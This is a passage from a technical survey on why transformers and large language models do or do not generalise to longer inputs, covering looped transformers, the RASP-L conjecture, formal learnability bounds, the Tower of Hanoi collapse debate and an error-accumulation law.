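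Looping also helped when the positions were already aligned. With Abacus embeddings, a model that used eight layers twice made half as many errors beyond the training lengths as one with sixteen separate layers. Looping and input injection together raised average accuracy on longer sums from 92.9% to 99.1%.

These networks repeat their layers a fixed number of times, so in a long sum they cannot move a carry across all the columns one by one before they start writing the answer. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) sets the number of repetitions equal to the number of digits. After training on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits, such a transformer did better on longer sums than transformers trained on ordinary next-token prediction, including one that repeated its layers a fixed number of times. The same method improved length generalisation on parity, where a fixed stack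 of layers has to use a shortcut. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) reports a similar advantage for looped attention on longer sequences of an artificial language.

If a network repeats its update more times for longer numbers, it has enough steps to move a carry across all the columns without the external memory that some other designs use. But training may still find weights that lose the carry. The Neural GPU repeated its update once per symbol, but most of those that Price and colleagues trained to add decimal numbers lost the carry within ten columns.

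## Predicting which tasks transformers will extend to longer inputs

Researchers had to train transformers on majority, the flip-flop, parity and addition to find out whether they would handle longer inputs, and the results differed greatly between tasks. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou and colleagues proposed predicting the outcome from the task alone, by writing its procedure in a small programming language modelled on attention. If the program is short, a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs. Other researchers have since proved versions of this rule, though mostly for idealised learners rather than gradient descent.

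### A programming language modelled on attention

RASP is a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. A RASP program turns a sequence of tokens into another sequence of the same length, and the last entry of the output is the prediction for the next token. RASP has two kinds of instruction. One works on each position separately, as a transformer's feed-forward layers do. The other imitates attention by comparing each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, using a yes-or-no test such as "equal", and averaging the values at the positions that pass.

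RASP programs cannot contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each line of a program needs at most one layer, and a compiler by Lindner and colleagues (2023) can translate RASP programs into transformer weights.

Suppose the task is to copy a string in which no symbol occurs twice, and the sign > marks both the start and the end of the string. After "> c a d >" the model should write "c a d >". In simplified notation, two lines are enough:

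```
previous = attend(key: position, query: position - 1, value: token, test: equal)
next     = attend(key: previous, query: token,        value: token, test: equal)
```

The first line gives every position a copy of the token before it. The second line looks for a position whose previous token matches the current token and returns the token at that position. The table shows the rows after the model has written the c.

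| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | > | c | a | d | > | c |
| Previous token | none | > | c | a | d | > |

The current token is c. Only position 3 comes right after a c, and it holds an a, so the program writes a. Researchers call this mechanism an *induction head*, and even simple transformers learn it reliably. Neither line of the program depends on the length of the string.

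The program fails when symbols repeat. In "> a b a a >", a is followed by b, by another a and by the end sign, so the second line averages three different tokens. A correct program would have to compute its position in the copy and find the matching place in the original, which takes arithmetic on positions.

### The conjecture

RASP allows operations, such as halving a position number, that a transformer could hardly learn in a form that works at every length. Positional vectors that support halving for 20 tokens may not support it for 50. Zhou and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version, RASP-L, where L stands for "learnable". All its variables are small whole numbers. A program may compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but may do no other arithmetic with positions. The one feature RASP-L adds is that attention can take a minimum or maximum instead of an average.

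The conjecture concerns transformers trained until they do almost perfectly on the training distribution. Such a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer can compute the correct next token at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program does the same.
3. The training data rule out every shorter RASP-L program that would go wrong on longer inputs.

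The first condition allows infinite weights, which avoid the dilution of attention in long inputs. The idea behind the conjecture is that training finds the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. This resembles the comparison with Solomonoff induction, except that program length is measured in a language suited to transformers. Zhou and colleagues call this idea a toy model and do not claim that trained weights resemble a compiled program.

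An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows why the choice of language matters. A transformer received 20 bits and had to answer 1 only if all of them were 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1, so a rule that ignored them fitted the data equally well. Abbe and colleagues (2023) measure simplicity by polynomial degree, and by that measure the simplest rule ignores bits that never change. In RASP-L, including those bits is simpler, because one line can search the whole string for a 0 and skipping the last five bits takes extra work. The trained transformer scored 100% on strings where 0s could appear only in the last five bits. Zhou and colleagues add that the result does not hold for plain feed-forward networks, which have no attention.

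### Tests of the conjecture

Zhou and colleagues tested standard transformers with learned positional vectors on four tasks with short RASP-L programs and three for which they could not write one.

| Task | Short program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | yes | trained to length 50, almost perfect at 100 |
| Copying without repeated symbols | yes | trained to 40, perfect at 50 |
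| Sorting | yes | trained to 35, strong at 50 |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | yes | trained to 10, about 50% at 60 |
| Copying strings of two symbols | no | failure |
| Addition, without aids | no | no better than chance with 5 extra tokens |
| Parity, without aids | no | no better than chance with 5 extra tokens |

The third condition mattered too. A model that learned to count from sequences of a single length did not generalise at all.

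Seven tasks are a small sample, and Zhou and colleagues drew up the restrictions after earlier work had shown that transformers struggle with addition and parity. Their stronger evidence comes from changing a task so that its program becomes shorter or longer, then checking whether generalisation changes as predicted.

With index hints, addition has a RASP-L program in either digit order, but the program for the usual order is much longer than the one for reversed digits. Models trained on either order generalised on random sums, which rarely contain long carries. Zhou and colleagues then tested 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. Most runs with reversed digits were perfect once the training sums exceeded 40 digits, but no run with the usual order generalised. The researchers next changed the training data for the usual order by first choosing a carry length and then a random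 sum with a carry of that length. Models trained on this data generalised even to the longest carries, as the third condition would suggest.

For parity, Zhou and colleagues labeled the bits and added a scratchpad that lists the label of each 1 together with the running parity. All the models trained on up to 40 bits then had perfect accuracy on 50 bits. A scratchpad can also make a task harder. For finding the most frequent symbol, they designed one that looks natural to a person but takes a longer program to produce than the answer itself, and it lowered the accuracy of the final answer.

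The conjecture does not predict how far a model will generalise. Finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable in general, so a researcher who finds no short program cannot be sure that none exists. RASP-L is also poorly suited to numerical methods such as the least-squares algorithm discussed earlier.

### Learning in the limit

Proving the conjecture requires a definition of successful learning that covers inputs of every length. The usual starting point is *identification in the limit*, which E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) adapts it to input length. A learner sees the right answers for all strings of up to $N$ symbols and proposes a rule, then repeats this as $N$ increases. It succeeds if, from some $N$ onwards, every rule it proposes is right on all strings.

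For many classes of rules, a simple learner succeeds by going through a list of all the rules in the class and proposing the first that fits the data. Suppose the true rule is number 1,000 on the list. Each of the 999 earlier rules either agrees with it everywhere or gives a wrong answer on some string. Once $N$ reaches the length of the longest string needed to rule out the wrong ones, the learner has discarded every wrong rule before number 1,000. This works whenever a program can produce the list, as it can for finite automata and for finite-precision transformers with or without a chain of thought.

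Gold also proved that no learner can do this for every computable function. In the proof, an opponent chooses the answers. It goes through all strings in order and starts by answering 0 to each. After each answer, it runs the learner's current program on upcoming strings. If the learner can learn the function that stays at 0 from then on, its program must at some point predict 0 for the next string. The opponent finds such a point, answers 1 there instead, and goes back to answering 0. Repeating this forever makes the learner wrong infinitely often. The opponent follows a fixed procedure, so its answers form a computable function that the learner has failed to identify.

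The theorem applies to gradient descent, as it does to any other method a computer can carry out, but it is a mild restriction in practice. The listing learner fails here because no program can list exactly those programs that always finish. If every program has a time limit, such as $n^3$ steps on an input of length $n$, a list exists and the learner works. A more practical weakness of learning in the limit is that there is no way to determine when the learner has reached the right rule, or how long the strings must be.

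### A formal version of the conjecture

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture in this framework. (A different team proved the result on self-training.) No single transformer with learned position vectors can read inputs of every length, so the theorem describes a sequence of transformers $T_1, T_2, \dots$ in which $T_n$ can read $n$ tokens.

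For each $n$, an idealised learner considers all transformers that match the target on every input of up to $n/2$ tokens. It then picks one whose complexity score $\mathcal{R}$ is close to the lowest possible:

$$\mathcal{R}(T_n) \le \frac{1}{n} + \inf_T \mathcal{R}(T).$$

The score adds up the number of layers and heads, the bits of precision and the sizes of the weights. It also includes a penalty on attention that depends only on position,

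$$\sum_{\text{heads}}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n} \big|p_1^T K^T Q\, p_j\big|^2,$$

where $p_j$ is the vector for position $j$, and $K$ and $Q$ are here a head's key and query weights. This term discourages accidental attention between positions too far apart to have occurred together in training.

A *limit transformer* is a single mathematical model that represents a whole sequence of transformers for increasing input lengths. It has unlimited context and finite-precision weights, and its attention scores include an extra term $\phi(j,i)$ for each pair of positions. Huang and colleagues require the positional vectors to repeat after a fixed number of positions, and the extra term to depend only on the distance between the two positions and be zero beyond a fixed distance. Such a transformer can distinguish odd from even positions and attend to tokens a few positions back. It cannot use position alone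 to find a token whose distance grows with the input, which is necessary for copying a string with repeated symbols.

The theorem states that a limit transformer of this kind computes the target if and only if the learner's scores stay bounded and, for all sufficiently large $n$, $T_n$ is right on all inputs of up to $n$ tokens, twice the length it was fitted to. The proof resembles the argument about lists. A bounded score leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one fails at some finite length, so beyond some length only right ones remain.

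The learning procedure in this theorem differs from ordinary training. It fits every possible input up to length $n/2$ and comes close to the global minimum of a score that developers do not use. The transformers also multiply their attention scores by the logarithm of the input length. Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights keep the positional penalty small in wide networks, so ordinary training may have a similar bias. They leave SGD and incomplete training data as open problems.

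To find out which tasks the theorem covers, they extended C-RASP, Yang and Chiang's (2024) relative of RASP, which counts the positions that pass a test instead of averaging their values. In C-RASP, majority is the single comparison $\#[1] > \#[0]$. The guarantee applies if a C-RASP program uses only the permitted information about positions.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority, balanced brackets, $a^nb^nc^n$ | a program exists |
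| Copying without repeated symbols | the guarantee applies |
| Parity | no such program exists |
| A simple form of the flip-flop | no such program exists |
| Copying any string, adding $n$-digit numbers | no such limit transformer exists |

In the proof for copying, two people each see half of the input. If a limit transformer of the permitted kind reads the whole input, the first person needs to send only about $C\log N$ bits for the second to work out everything the transformer computes in the second half, where $N$ is the length of each half and $C$ is fixed. But checking whether two random bit strings of length $N$ are identical requires about $N$ bits, which exceeds $C\log N$ when $N$ is large enough. The result for addition is consistent with the success of Abacus embeddings, which supply positional information that the theorem excludes.

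The guarantee for $a^nb^nc^n$ depends on another idealisation, that the numbers inside the transformer have unlimited precision except in the attention scores. At $n=1{,}000$, one extra b changes the share of b's by only about 0.0002. A real network that compares shares would need increasingly accurate weights as strings get longer, much as a leaky counter does.

Huang and colleagues tested the predictions on eight algorithmic problems and 17 languages that finite automata can recognise. They trained transformers on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the four, although LSTMs do well on all 17. This is good evidence that the theory separates easy tasks from hard ones. It is weaker evidence about typical training runs, because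 the researchers searched for training settings that worked well at lengths up to 100, and three times the training length is a modest extrapolation.

### How long the training inputs must be

Training on longer inputs can matter more than using a larger model. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nogueira and colleagues (2021) in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights, trained on 15-digit sums, could not add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30 digits allowed some generalisation to 60.

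The theorem about limit transformers guarantees that a sufficient training length exists but does not give its value. Chen and colleagues study how the necessary length depends on the complexity of the true rule. Their learner picks the simplest rule that fits all strings up to length $N$, and they prove that no other learner can succeed with shorter strings in the worst case. The necessary length is the smallest $N$ for which any two different rules, up to the given complexity, disagree on at least one string of length at most $N$.

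| Class of rules | Measure of complexity | Training length that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | $c$ states | $2c-2$ |
| Restricted one-layer C-RASP | whole numbers up to $T$ | of order $T^2$ |
| Restricted two-layer C-RASP | numbers up to $T$, $K$ heads | $T^{O(K)}$ |
| Context-free grammars | size of the grammar | no computable bound |

Parity needs an automaton with two states, so the seven strings of up to two bits, including the empty string, are enough to distinguish it from any other rule that an automaton of that size can compute. A learner biased toward automata with few states could therefore identify parity from seven examples. A transformer trained by gradient descent has a different simplicity bias, and it fails on strings a few bits longer than the thousands it was trained on.

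The one-layer rules accept a string of length $n$ if

$$a\cdot(\text{number of ones}) - b\,n - d > 0,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $d$ are whole numbers no larger than $T$ in size. If $d=0$, the rule tests whether the share of ones exceeds $b/a$. Two different cut-offs of this kind are at least $1/T^2$ apart, so some string of length $T^2$ has a share of ones that tells them apart. The two-layer rules apply $K$ such tests to every beginning of the string and then compare weighted counts of how often each test succeeded.

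Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, give bounds for limit transformers directly, and allow small errors. Take two one-layer limit transformers with $p$ bits of precision whose outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every input up to length $N$. Their outputs then differ by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ on inputs of any length, provided that $N$ is of the order of the larger of two terms:

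$$2^{p/\gamma} \qquad\text{and}\qquad s^6\,\Delta^7\left(\frac{\tau L}{\varepsilon}\right)^2.$$

Here $L$ measures the size of the weights, $\Delta$ is the number of positions after which the positional vectors repeat, $s$ is the number of symbols, and $\tau$ is how far back the local term reaches. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest nonzero gap between two possible attention scores. With 16 bits, the first term is 65,536 if the margin is 1 and about 4.3 billion if the margin is 0.5.

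The first term ensures that attention to every token without the highest score rounds to zero. Izzo and colleagues show that for any long string there is a short one with nearly the same proportions of tokens receiving attention. Each transformer gives nearly the same output on both strings, so if two transformers agree on short strings, they must nearly agree on long ones. Izzo and colleagues also prove a bound for two-layer transformers, assuming infinite precision and no positional information in the second layer. This bound can grow exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

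### Where no bound can be computed

Chen and colleagues showed that a computable bound on the training length exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two rules are equivalent. Given such a bound, an algorithm can decide equivalence by comparing the two rules on every string up to that length. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can decide equivalence for context-free grammars, so no computable bound exists for them.

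Yang and colleagues proved that the same is true of C-RASP, even for programs with two layers. Their proof uses equations with whole-number unknowns. Yuri Matiyasevich had proved that no algorithm can always decide whether such equations have a solution. For any set of these equations, Yang and colleagues construct a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its symbols solve the equations. To express $x\cdot y=z$, the program requires $n$ copies of the symbol x, followed by $m$ blocks that each contain one y and $n$ copies of z, so the string has $n$ x's, $m$ y's and $nm$ z's. Extra marker symbols let the program check by counting that every block has the right size.

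An algorithm that could decide whether two C-RASP programs are equivalent could also determine whether the equations have a solution, by comparing this program with one that accepts nothing. No algorithm can do that, so although some finite training length is enough for all programs up to a given size, no computable function of the size bounds that length. Even a learner that knows the maximum size and can see every string up to any length it requests cannot calculate when to stop. The result also holds for transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention.

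The bounds from Chen and colleagues and from Izzo and colleagues still hold because they cover narrower classes. Chen and colleagues' two-layer programs have no constant terms, so they cannot express a condition such as "at most four more a's than b's". Izzo and colleagues require the outputs of the layers between attention layers to change gradually as their inputs change, but known translations of C-RASP into transformers use sudden jumps.

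If the transformer also rounds inside attention, there is again a computable bound on the training length it needs. Yang and colleagues show that such a transformer can count only up to a fixed threshold, and that a training length exponential in the transformer's size is enough. Some tasks need inputs that long. For example, a network with $p$ bits of precision can test whether a string contains at least $2^p$ a's, and with $p=20$ no string shorter than about a million symbols contains that many. Yang and colleagues offer these results as one reason why length generalisation fails in practice. But the results concern the hardest rules in each class, and most of the failures in experiments involve much simpler rules.

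### From idealised learners to gradient descent

All of these bounds assume that the learner fits every string up to some length. They show what those strings determine, but SGD trains on only a sample of them and may settle on a different rule that fits the sample. Proofs about gradient descent itself cover much narrower cases. One such proof is the earlier result on chains of instructions. Izzo and colleagues cite another, by Wang and colleagues (2024), in which gradient descent trains a one-layer transformer to select particular tokens from inputs of any length.

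Izzo and colleagues also trained one-layer and two-layer transformers on tasks that their theory covers. In one task, the answer was the average of every $p$-th token. In another, the model had to find earlier occurrences of the last few tokens and predict what usually followed. As the test inputs grew longer, the error levelled off, at a lower value when the training inputs were longer and at a higher value when the task was more complex. A trained transformer's error therefore need not keep growing with length, at least when the answer depends on proportions rather than on a long chain of steps. Some error remained, however, so the models had learned the tasks only approximately.

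In October 2026, Henry and colleagues studied a setting closer to ordinary training, limiting the number of examples as well as their length. Their main learner, Guess & Check, draws random weights until a network fits all the training examples. It is the same kind of Bayesian learner that Mingard and colleagues compared with SGD. Henry and colleagues use it because SGD, like Guess & Check, seems to favour solutions that fill a large part of the space of weights. Their transformers have no positional encoding and round the result of every operation. The target is a transformer of the same kind, no larger than the one being trained.

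Two such transformers that agree on all strings up to some length $C$ agree on every string. To see why, imagine a machine that reads a string and records whether the two have disagreed yet. With this kind of rounding, the machine never returns to a state it has left, and it passes through at most $C$ states before reaching a final one. With an alphabet of $s$ symbols, a random symbol moves it on with probability at least $1/s$. The chance that a string of $K$ random symbols reaches a final state is therefore at least

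$$a(K) = \Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(K,1/s)\ge C\big),$$

the probability of at least $C$ successes in $K$ attempts. After training on $N$ random strings of up to $K$ symbols, the error rate on longer random strings is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{B}{N\,a(K)},$$

where $B$ depends on the sizes of the two networks, the precision and the required confidence. For an alphabet of two symbols and $C=20$, the table shows how $a(K)$ changes the number of strings needed for the same guarantee.

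| Training length $K$ | $a(K)$ | Strings needed, relative to very long ones |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000001 | about 1,000,000 |
| 30 | 0.049 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 80 | nearly 1 | 1 |

Doubling the length from 20 to 40 halves the number of strings that fit into a fixed number of tokens, but improves the guarantee by a factor of about 300,000. Doubling it again to 80 improves the guarantee by almost nothing, so the tokens are better used for more strings than for longer ones. Below length 20 there is no guarantee, however many strings the learner is trained on. Henry and colleagues also prove that for some targets and input distributions the error is as large as the guarantee allows, up to a constant factor.

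The main part of $B$ grows with the trained network's size times the target's size for Guess & Check, but with the square of the trained network's size for a learner that may pick any network that fits the data. A large network that learns a simple rule should therefore need fewer examples than the older kind of bound implies, and Henry and colleagues report that their experiments are consistent with this.

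They also tested the trade-off between the length and number of training strings. They trained transformers on a formal language with different combinations of the two at five token budgets, then measured accuracy on strings five times as long as those in training. They report that the results support the theory, including its prediction that using tokens for longer strings can be far better than using them for more strings. The theory thus seems useful for choosing training data for real transformers, although predicting which combination works best is an easier test than predicting how large the errors will be.

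## Language models on the Tower of Hanoi and other long tasks

The networks in the earlier experiments mostly learned a single task from data made for it. Large language models learn from ordinary text, including explanations of many procedures, and can write a long chain of thought before answering. The Tower of Hanoi is a much-debated test of whether they can follow a known procedure for many steps. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of $n$ disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

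To move $n$ disks, the player moves the $n-1$ smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the $n-1$ smaller ones on top of it. This takes $M_n = 2M_{n-1}+1$ moves, or $2^n-1$ in total. A simple rule produces the same moves one at a time. On odd-numbered moves, the smallest disk moves one peg in a fixed direction. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

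Each move is about as easy as adding one column of digits if the player knows where the disks are. A model that writes down only its moves has to find each disk's most recent move in the text, much as a transformer has to find the latest write in the flip-flop task. With eight disks, the second-largest disk moves only twice, 128 moves apart.

### The collapse at about eight disks

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers analysed 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and solutions did not have to be the shortest possible.

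Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. At eight disks or more, almost none of the solutions in its chain of thought were right. A constant error rate per move does not explain the drop, because a model that solved 95% of five-disk puzzles would then still solve about 66% of eight-disk puzzles. The accuracy of every reasoning model in the study declined gradually and then collapsed to nearly zero, though at different puzzle sizes.

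As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer chains of thought. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, they started writing shorter ones, although most were far from their length limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reads this as a sign that the models implicitly recognised they could not finish and reduced their effort.

When the prompt supplied the algorithm, performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have trouble following logical steps, since carrying out a given procedure should be easier than finding one. But if the models already knew the procedure, the prompt added nothing, and the result shows only that their difficulty was in carrying it out.

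One of their observations is harder to reconcile with a model that follows a fixed procedure. Claude got through more than 100 moves of the ten-disk puzzle before its first error, but failed before move 50 with twelve disks. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins by moving the top ten to the target peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the ten-disk solution. A program that worked through the moves one by one would do the same thing on both puzzles up to that point. Chance may account for part of the difference, since there were only 25 answers per size. If chance doesn't explain all of it, the size of the whole problem must have affected how Claude handled the early moves.

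### Output limits, impossible puzzles and scoring

Critics replied that the test measured something other than reasoning. A full solution doubles in length with each added disk, and Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write at most 64,000 tokens. The table assumes ten tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
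| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

By this estimate, the models could not have written out a solution for 13 disks or more, even if they knew how to solve the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks from a revised version of their paper. But the limit does not explain the failures at eight or ten disks, where the list of moves takes up a small part of the available space.

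A second objection concerns River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* points out that some of the starting positions had no solution, and the models got no credit on those puzzles. The revised version keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The models' failure with three pairs still stands, since that puzzle can be solved in 11 moves and Claude typically went wrong after about four.

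*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also objects to the scoring, which counts an answer as right only if every part is right. Even a tiny error rate therefore gives a low score on a long enough answer. To test whether models know the procedure without making them write out every move, the *Comment* asked several of them for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy, in fewer than 5,000 tokens.

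These preliminary tests show that the models could produce the recursive algorithm. But a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook example, so a model may reproduce it from memory without being able to execute it. This hardly matters in practice, because a computer can run the program, but it means that writing the program doesn't show that training has produced weights that carry out the procedure at any length.

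The *Comment* adds that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a fixed rule, whereas other puzzles offer many options at each step and require a search. This may explain why models managed 100 moves of the Tower of Hanoi but only four of River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest instead that models did worse on River Crossing because large versions of it are rare on the web, and so probably rare in the training data.

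### An error law with two parameters

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) attribute the collapse to small errors that add up inside attention. Their theory is a quantitative version of the compounding argument and has four assumptions.

1. For each task there is a small ideal transformer that gives the right answer on every input. A language model working on that task behaves like an *effective model* with the same architecture but slightly different weights.
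2. Before each output token, the two small models produce slightly different lists of numbers. The difference is an error vector. The effective model writes a wrong token when the length of this vector exceeds a threshold $\tau$.
3. The largest error vector in an answer has $q$ independent components. Over all possible inputs, each component follows a bell curve centred on zero.
4. The variance of each component is $\sigma^2c^{2\alpha}$, where $c$ measures the length of the task.

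The threshold has the same role as the margin in the earlier discussion of rounding. An answer is right if its largest error stays below the threshold. Raju and Netrapalli use the largest error because the same slightly wrong weights produce every token, so errors at different tokens are not independent.

The exponent $\alpha$ depends on how the errors from attention to irrelevant tokens combine. As in the earlier recursion, errors in random directions partly cancel, so their total grows like $\sqrt{c}$ and $\alpha=1/2$. If the errors point in the same direction, their total grows like $c$ and $\alpha=1$. This is plausible when the text repeats a few symbols many times, because the same symbol can cause the same error every time.

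The accuracy $a$ is the probability that the squared components add up to less than $\tau^2$. With $r=q\sigma^2/\tau^2$, the result is

$$a = \frac{\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\ \frac{q}{2rc^{2\alpha}}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)}, \qquad \gamma(x,y)=\int_0^y t^{x-1}e^{-t}\,dt,$$

where $\Gamma(x)$ is the same integral taken to infinity. Raju and Netrapalli set $\alpha$ to 1, which leaves two numbers to fit for each model and task. They interpret $r$ as a noise rate and $q$ as the number of directions in which a plausible error can go.

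For $q=2$ and $\alpha=1$ the integral is easy to work out, and the formula becomes

$$a = 1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{rc^2}\right).$$

The table uses $r=0.0001$ and compares this with a constant error rate chosen to give the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length $c$ | Two-parameter law | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

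Accuracy under the two-parameter law stays near 100% for longer than under a constant error rate and then drops faster, so it looks more like a collapse. On very long tasks, however, accuracy is higher under the law. A constant error rate multiplies the chance of success by the same factor at every further step, whereas under the law some inputs happen to produce very little error, and the model gets those right even when they are long.

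How slowly accuracy falls at great lengths follows from the formula. When $c$ is large, the second argument of $\gamma$ is small. For small $y$, the factor $e^{-t}$ in the integral is close to 1, so $\gamma(x,y)\approx y^x/x$. Therefore

$$a \approx \left(\frac{q}{2r}\right)^{q/2}\frac{c^{-\alpha q}}{\Gamma(1+q/2)},$$

which is proportional to $c^{-\alpha q}$. The main text of the paper prints $c^{-2\alpha q}$, but its appendix derives the same expression as here, so the factor of 2 seems to be a slip. The example confirms this. Going from $c=2{,}000$ to $c=20{,}000$ reduces accuracy from 0.25% to 0.0025%, a factor of 100, as $c^{-2}$ predicts. The printed exponent would give a factor of 10,000.

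The law also predicts how much the usable length would grow if the weights were more accurate. The typical size of the largest error equals the threshold at $c=1/\sqrt{r}$, which is 100 in the example. If every error in attention became ten times smaller, $r$ would fall by a factor of 100 and the usable length would grow tenfold. The earlier recursion gives the same gain for errors that add up without being amplified.

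### How well the law fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. For most lengths they ran 200 problems per model. Their version of the Tower of Hanoi always has ten disks and asks for only the first $c$ moves. It labels the disks in random order, to make memorised solutions useless, and gives the model an algorithm. For example, the model finds the disk for move 12 by writing 12 in binary as 1100. The first 1 from the right is in the third place, so the third-smallest disk moves.

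The table gives $1/\sqrt{r}$, calculated from their fitted values. At this length, the formula puts accuracy between 55% and 73%, depending on $q$.

| Task | Unit of length | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list | entries | 61 | 66 | 141 |
| Repeatedly multiplying and adding | steps | 102 | 45 | 132 |
| Largest sum without neighbouring entries | entries | 88 | 51 | 82 |
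| Tower of Hanoi | moves | 62 | 34 | 115 |
| Addition | digits | 16 | 16 | formula fails |
| Addition by a prescribed method | digits | 24 | 32 | 21 |
| Binary addition | digits | 11 | 15 | 14 |
| Multiplying by 7,869 | digits | 7 | 8 | 11 |

The formula described most of the 24 combinations well, including the Tower of Hanoi, where accuracy collapsed, as Shojaee and colleagues had found. Raju and Netrapalli attribute the collapse to accumulated noise rather than a failure of reasoning, since the prompt contained a simple algorithm. They offer the same explanation in response to the claim in *Faith and Fate* that transformers struggle to combine operations.

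On plain addition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy did not follow the curve at all. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, no single effective model could describe its accuracy. To test this, they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and prescribed seven steps, including splitting the numbers into digits, reversing them and pairing them up. With these instructions, Pro's accuracy followed the curve.

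This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because the new prompt changed more than the choice of method. Also, the fitted $q$ for Pro in this test was only 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of error directions. But if the explanation is right, the model had several partial methods for addition instead of one algorithm with slightly wrong weights, so the compounding argument's premise does not apply to it.

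A good fit is also weak evidence for the mechanism, because many formulas with two adjustable numbers can produce a plateau followed by a steep fall. Setting $\alpha$ to $1/2$ fitted the data as well as setting it to 1, and the best value on average was 0.74, so the experiments do not determine whether the errors point in the same direction. Raju and Netrapalli preferred 1 because it usually gives small values of $q$, although these still range up to 13.9. The theory as it stands also can't hold at unlimited lengths, because the assumed variance grows forever, while the total error from misplaced attention has an upper limit since attention shares add up to 1.

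The paper does not examine the language models' internal calculations or establish whether training could produce the ideal weights. It discloses that Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which develops two of the three models.

A change in the prompt provides stronger support for the mechanism. If errors come from attention to the wrong tokens, labels that make the right ones easier to find should help. Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn both factors of a multiplication into polynomials, so that every digit carried a label for its place. The length $1/\sqrt{r}$ rose from about 7 digits to 16, and Flash did better than Pro with the ordinary prompt. Index hints similarly help small transformers with addition. But the polynomial method also spelled out more intermediate steps, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

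### Running totals and errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) removed planning from the test. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from $-99$ to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In every turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The model needs no strategy or outside knowledge, so any mistake is a mistake in execution.

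They define the horizon $H_s$ as the length at which a model completes a fraction $s$ of its runs without a mistake. For a constant accuracy $p$ per step and no recovery, this extends the earlier formula for a 50% chance of success to any $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% makes every horizon about ten times as long, though it adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that benchmarks made of short problems can therefore hide large gains on long ones.

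In the first experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families received one word per turn and had to answer without a chain of thought. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models went much longer without a mistake than smaller ones, although their accuracy on the first turn was about the same. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as a run went on.

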